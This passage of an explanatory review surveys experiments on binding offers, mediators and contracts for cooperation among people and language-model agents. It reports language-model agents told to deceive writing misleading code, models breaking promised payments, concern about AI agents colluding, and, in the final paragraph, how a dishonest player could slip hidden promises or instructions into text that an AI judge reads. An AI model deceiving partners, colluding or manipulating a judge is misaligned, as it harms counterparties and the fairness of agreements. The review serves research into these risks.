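Many players still defected, partly because they offered too little. About a third of pairs of offers did not make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Cooperation was also less common when an offer was just large enough to leave the recipient indifferent between cooperating and defecting if the other player cooperated. More generous offers raised cooperation by another 18 to 38 percentage points. Charness and colleagues suggest that players may resent a partner who offers the bare minimum, and turning down such an offer costs them little.

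Equal offers worked best, although standard theory gives no reason why they should. When the offers in the first game were suitable and equal, both players cooperated 77% of the time. The figure was 52% when unequal offers brought the players' payoffs closer together and 40% when they pushed them further apart. (The first and last of these figures each rest on only about 20 cases.)

Participants could pay only for their partner's cooperation. They could not promise payments that depended on their own actions, the kind of promise that gives Rose an unfair advantage in Jackson and Wilkie's model of side payments. The experimenters also enforced every offer, so participants could be sure their partners would pay. The experiment therefore shows that people use credible commitments and gain from them, but not that they can make their commitments credible themselves.

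### Mediators

Players can also bind themselves by delegating to a mediator, a third party (possibly a computer program) that chooses actions for them. The mediator announces its whole plan in advance, and what it does for one player can depend on who else has delegated. Participation is voluntary, and the mediator need not fine or pay anyone. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a mediator to a navigation system that plans routes jointly for the drivers who choose to use it.

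Suppose a mediator will exchange the caps if both Bill and Rose delegate, but won't hand over the cap of anyone who delegates alone. If Rose delegates, Bill gets 2 by delegating, 1 by keeping his cap and 0 by handing it over himself. If Rose acts for herself, the mediator doesn't hand over Bill's cap, and Bill would have wanted to keep it anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse for Bill than acting for himself.

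These are the same payoffs as for the program that cooperates only with its exact copy. With a mediator, Bill and Rose have to trust it and give it control of their caps, but they don't have to write matching programs or read each other's code.

In Chicken, the mediator could swerve for both drivers if both delegate. If only one delegates, the mediator could dare on that driver's behalf, but the two would crash if the other driver also dared. It would be safer for the mediator to dare only one time in six, as in the random equilibrium. A driver who stays out then expects 8/3 whether they dare or swerve, which is less than the 3 they would get by joining, so they still have reason to delegate.

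### Testing five mechanisms on language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared mediators and contracts against repetition and two kinds of reputation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. They told each model to maximise its own points.

The models played four games:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** The payoffs were the same as in the cap exchange.
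- **Traveler's dilemma:** Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both players get that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other gets it minus $2. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, which leads both to name $2.
- **Trust game:** One player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns.
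- **Public goods game:** Each of three players decides whether to give up 1 point so that all three receive half a point.

With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of playing again after each round. With reputation, partners changed every round, and each model saw its new partner's recent history. A fuller version also included the earlier histories of that partner's past partners. With mediators or contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, the models voted, and they played under the winning proposal. Each model could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or accept the contract.

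A theorem in the paper explains why these mechanisms might work. Suppose a game has a Nash equilibrium, but every player prefers the same alternative combination of actions. With a mediator or a contract, the players can get the payoffs from that combination in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They can also do so with repetition or the fuller form of reputation, if another round is likely enough. In the proof, players choose the preferred actions and switch to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates.

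In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a game with an 80% chance of continuing after each round lasts five rounds on average. A player who always cooperates with a cooperator expects 10 points. A player who defects from the start gets 3 points in the first round and expects 4 more from later rounds of mutual defection, for a total of 7.

The theorem does not cover the simpler form of reputation, for which the researchers show only an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The difficulty is that players must be willing to punish cheats, but later partners who cannot see what the punished player had done before may mistake the punisher for a cheat.

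The researchers scaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, simpler history | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

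Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most games. With a mechanism, cooperating raised the models' own payoffs, and they most often explained their choices in those terms rather than by concern for the other players.

The last column comes from a calculation based on the games the models had already played. It starts with equal numbers of each model and repeatedly increases the share of those with above-average payoffs, as if users were switching to more successful models. The models themselves do not learn. Without a mechanism, this selection favours defectors, so the little cooperation there was nearly disappears. With a mediator or a contract, it mainly removes models that use the mechanism badly. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but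 still picked an action at random so that it would be unpredictable. It averaged only 0.24 with a mediator, compared with 0.87 for the reasoning version of Gemini.

Contracts did better than mediators before selection, partly because the weaker models accepted contracts more reliably than they delegated to mediators. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, so the group often needed only one good proposal.

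The contracts produced cooperation but did not ensure that the models shared the gains equally, since a contract can also transfer payoffs from one player to another. The version of Gemini that did not reason first averaged 1.14 with contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.56, and the researchers found it "overly nice" in some cases.

The results for reputation were the most puzzling. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, although they should have had more reason to trust it. They also cooperated less when they were given more history and when further rounds were more likely, even though a higher chance of further rounds should have strengthened the incentive to cooperate. Players may not find an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates even when one exists, and mutual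 defection remains an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms.

The researchers collected more than 50,000 decisions but tried each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times. The averages are also uncertain, by about ±0.14 for repetition and ±0.04 for contracts. The advantage of contracts over reputation is therefore much clearer than the advantage of mediators over repetition.

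### Contracts in code and in conversation

In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts on AI agents that learn by trial and error. The agents could agree to transfer rewards to one another, but the form of the contract was fixed and they bargained only over a number in it. Tewolde and colleagues note that some contracts of this kind can rule out inefficient equilibria but may divide the gains very unequally.

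Language models can negotiate the terms of a contract themselves. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested this with a game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite corner. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for neutral squares. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so each player can finish with 10 of their 16 chips, for a combined score of 140.

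The players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but these promises were not binding without a contract. On average, players failed to make 32% of the payments they promised, sometimes because they no longer had the right chip. This failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

For the code-like contracts, the players first discussed which squares each would pay for. A separate model, the judge, turned their agreement into a structured list, which both players had to accept. The game then made the payments automatically. A player who could not make a promised payment scored zero.

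For natural-language contracts, the judge worked without a list, rereading the whole conversation on every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the proposed move.

In CT-Bench, code-like contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum, recovering about half of what they were losing without contracts. Contracts produced a larger increase in CoopEval, but the starting point was different. CT-Bench players could trade without a contract, and on some boards one or both could finish alone. Across all the boards, players who never dealt with each other could have earned up to half the maximum.

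On boards where each player needed the other's chips, the form of the contract made a large difference.

| Contract | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Code-like | 79% |
| Natural language | 46% |

Code-like and natural-language contracts covered about the same number of squares, roughly 1.3 per player. But on these boards each player needed two chips from the other, so most pairs still had to make further deals during the game. Pairs proposed an average of 3.0 such deals per game and accepted 1.4 under code-like contracts, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted under natural-language ones. When models turned down a deal, they said their contract made it unnecessary in 74% of cases under code-like contracts and 94% under natural-language ones.

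The natural-language contracts did worse than no contract because the models relied on them for more than they covered. A missing square may be easier to notice in a list than in a friendly conversation, which can give the impression that everything is settled. Economists who study incomplete contracts usually look at a different problem, in which the parties know that they have left something out.

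A short list is enough for a board with 16 squares, but even a code-like contract would be hard to write for a more complicated task. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* points out that agents who want to contract over joint actions may have to specify what they would agree to in every possible state.

On boards where only one player could finish alone, code-like contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger player could have demanded more for its help. For instance, it could have paid for one of its partner's moves in return for having two of its own paid for, a net gain of 5 points. To find such a deal, it would often have had to plan a new route through squares it could not cross without help. Instead, the models tended to agree that each player would pay for the same number of squares.

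A third kind of contract let players promise each other up to 20 points for reaching the goal. On boards with a stronger player, 39% of these contracts gave points to only one player. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it demands gained on average 7.4 points more than they promised in return. As in CoopEval, being able to transfer points made it easier to reward cooperation, but also easier for one side to take most of the gains.

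Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once on each board, although they ran GPT-4.1 five times. They also paired each model only with a copy of itself, so the results may not carry over to agents from different developers.

### Can language models read each other's programs?

In the experiments with contracts and mediators, outside software carried out the agreement. Program games don't need such software, but the players or their programs must be able to work out what other programs will do.

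In *Learning in Two-Player Games Between Transparent Opponents* (2020), Hutter studied agents that could see each other's policies as they learned. The agents did not settle on cooperation. Transparency makes conditional cooperation possible, but learners still have to discover it.

Language models can analyse a program without learning from thousands of games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and replaced revealing class names. When they also replaced almost all the other names with meaningless strings, it was still right 84% of the time, so it must have relied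 largely on the structure of the code.

If a program could recognise both cooperators and cheats 88% of the time, Gauthier's constrained maximizers would do better than straightforward maximizers once the constrained maximizers made up about 16% of the population. But the test was easier than the one constrained maximizers would face. A program that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move both pass as cooperators, although only the second punishes defection. The strategies also came from a public library and were not written to fool a language model.

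Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They gave it one of three goals: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to use deception where this helped. Each program could read the opponent's code while playing ten rounds. Each agent then saw the results and its opponent's program and wrote a new program, repeating this until it had submitted ten.

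In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and many came to resemble tit for tat. In a game where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour, the programs generally became more complicated. Only deceptive agents often wrote code designed mainly to mislead, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. Cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types.

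As in CoopEval, the researchers calculated which types of agent would spread if those with higher payoffs became more common. Even with fully readable code, the game affected which type survived. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on how it started.

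The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round of the contest and much less later. The agents relied increasingly on what had happened in earlier rounds, so repeated play may explain much of their cooperation. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether disclosing code can support cooperation in a single encounter, which is the main appeal of program equilibrium.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, also gave a language model another agent's code. Their system asked o4-mini to write the best response to the partner's program, then used the resulting scores and error messages to improve the answer. The agents quickly found the best outcome in three small coordination games, including one with a safer but worse option and heavy penalties for failing to match. In a more complicated task, where two agents had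 to collect food together, performance was unstable and fell in the later stages.

In all these games, the same outcome was best for both agents, so neither could gain by breaking a promise or disguising its code. Unlike FairBot, the finished programs didn't read the partner's code themselves; the model read it beforehand and wrote an ordinary program in response. The experiment is therefore evidence that language models can use disclosed code to coordinate, but it does not test commitment.

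### How far the findings agree

The clearest gains came when agents could make commitments that somebody else enforced. Binding offers roughly doubled cooperation in Andreoni and Varian's experiment and roughly quadrupled it in the games Charness and colleagues studied. Contracts also helped language models, as long as the models understood what the contracts covered. The experiments on code show that models can often predict what a program will do, but not yet that reading another agent's code makes it safe to rely on that agent.

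The higher scores in CoopEval do not show that models use commitments better than people do. The models could propose any contract and vote on the proposals, while the students had to choose their offers separately and at the same time. The starting levels of cooperation also differed, as people cooperated 11% to 26% of the time without binding offers, while most of the newer models hardly cooperated at all. A fair comparison would give both groups the same game, the same chance to negotiate and the same kind of contract.

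### What the experiments leave out

The stakes were low. The students in the experiment by Charness and colleagues earned about $15 for an hour, and the models played for points. People or companies with millions of dollars at risk would have more reason both to look for loopholes and to write careful contracts.

The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. In CoopEval, the weakest models generally made the worst use of mediators and contracts, so later models might cooperate more. They might also be better at writing unfair contracts that look fair to a weaker partner.

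None of the experiments paired people with AI agents. People often keep promises that nobody enforces, while the models in CT-Bench varied greatly in how often they did so. People could therefore lose a lot by trusting AI agents as they trust each other, or miss good deals with reliable agents by trusting none of them.

The experiments measured the players' gains, which can differ from society's. Charness and colleagues warn that firms could use binding payments to keep prices high, and Tewolde and colleagues raise a similar concern about collusion between AI agents.

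Above all, the agents had little opportunity to attack the commitment mechanisms. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's deceptive agents could write misleading programs, but they could not disclose one program and run another. In CT-Bench, the judge was neutral and usually interpreted the agreements correctly. With a natural-language contract, a dishonest player could include a sentence in the negotiation that the partner would overlook but the judge would later read as a promise, or even try to give the judge instructions. A list that both players have approved is harder to manipulate like this, but each player still has to check that the judge wrote down what they agreed.
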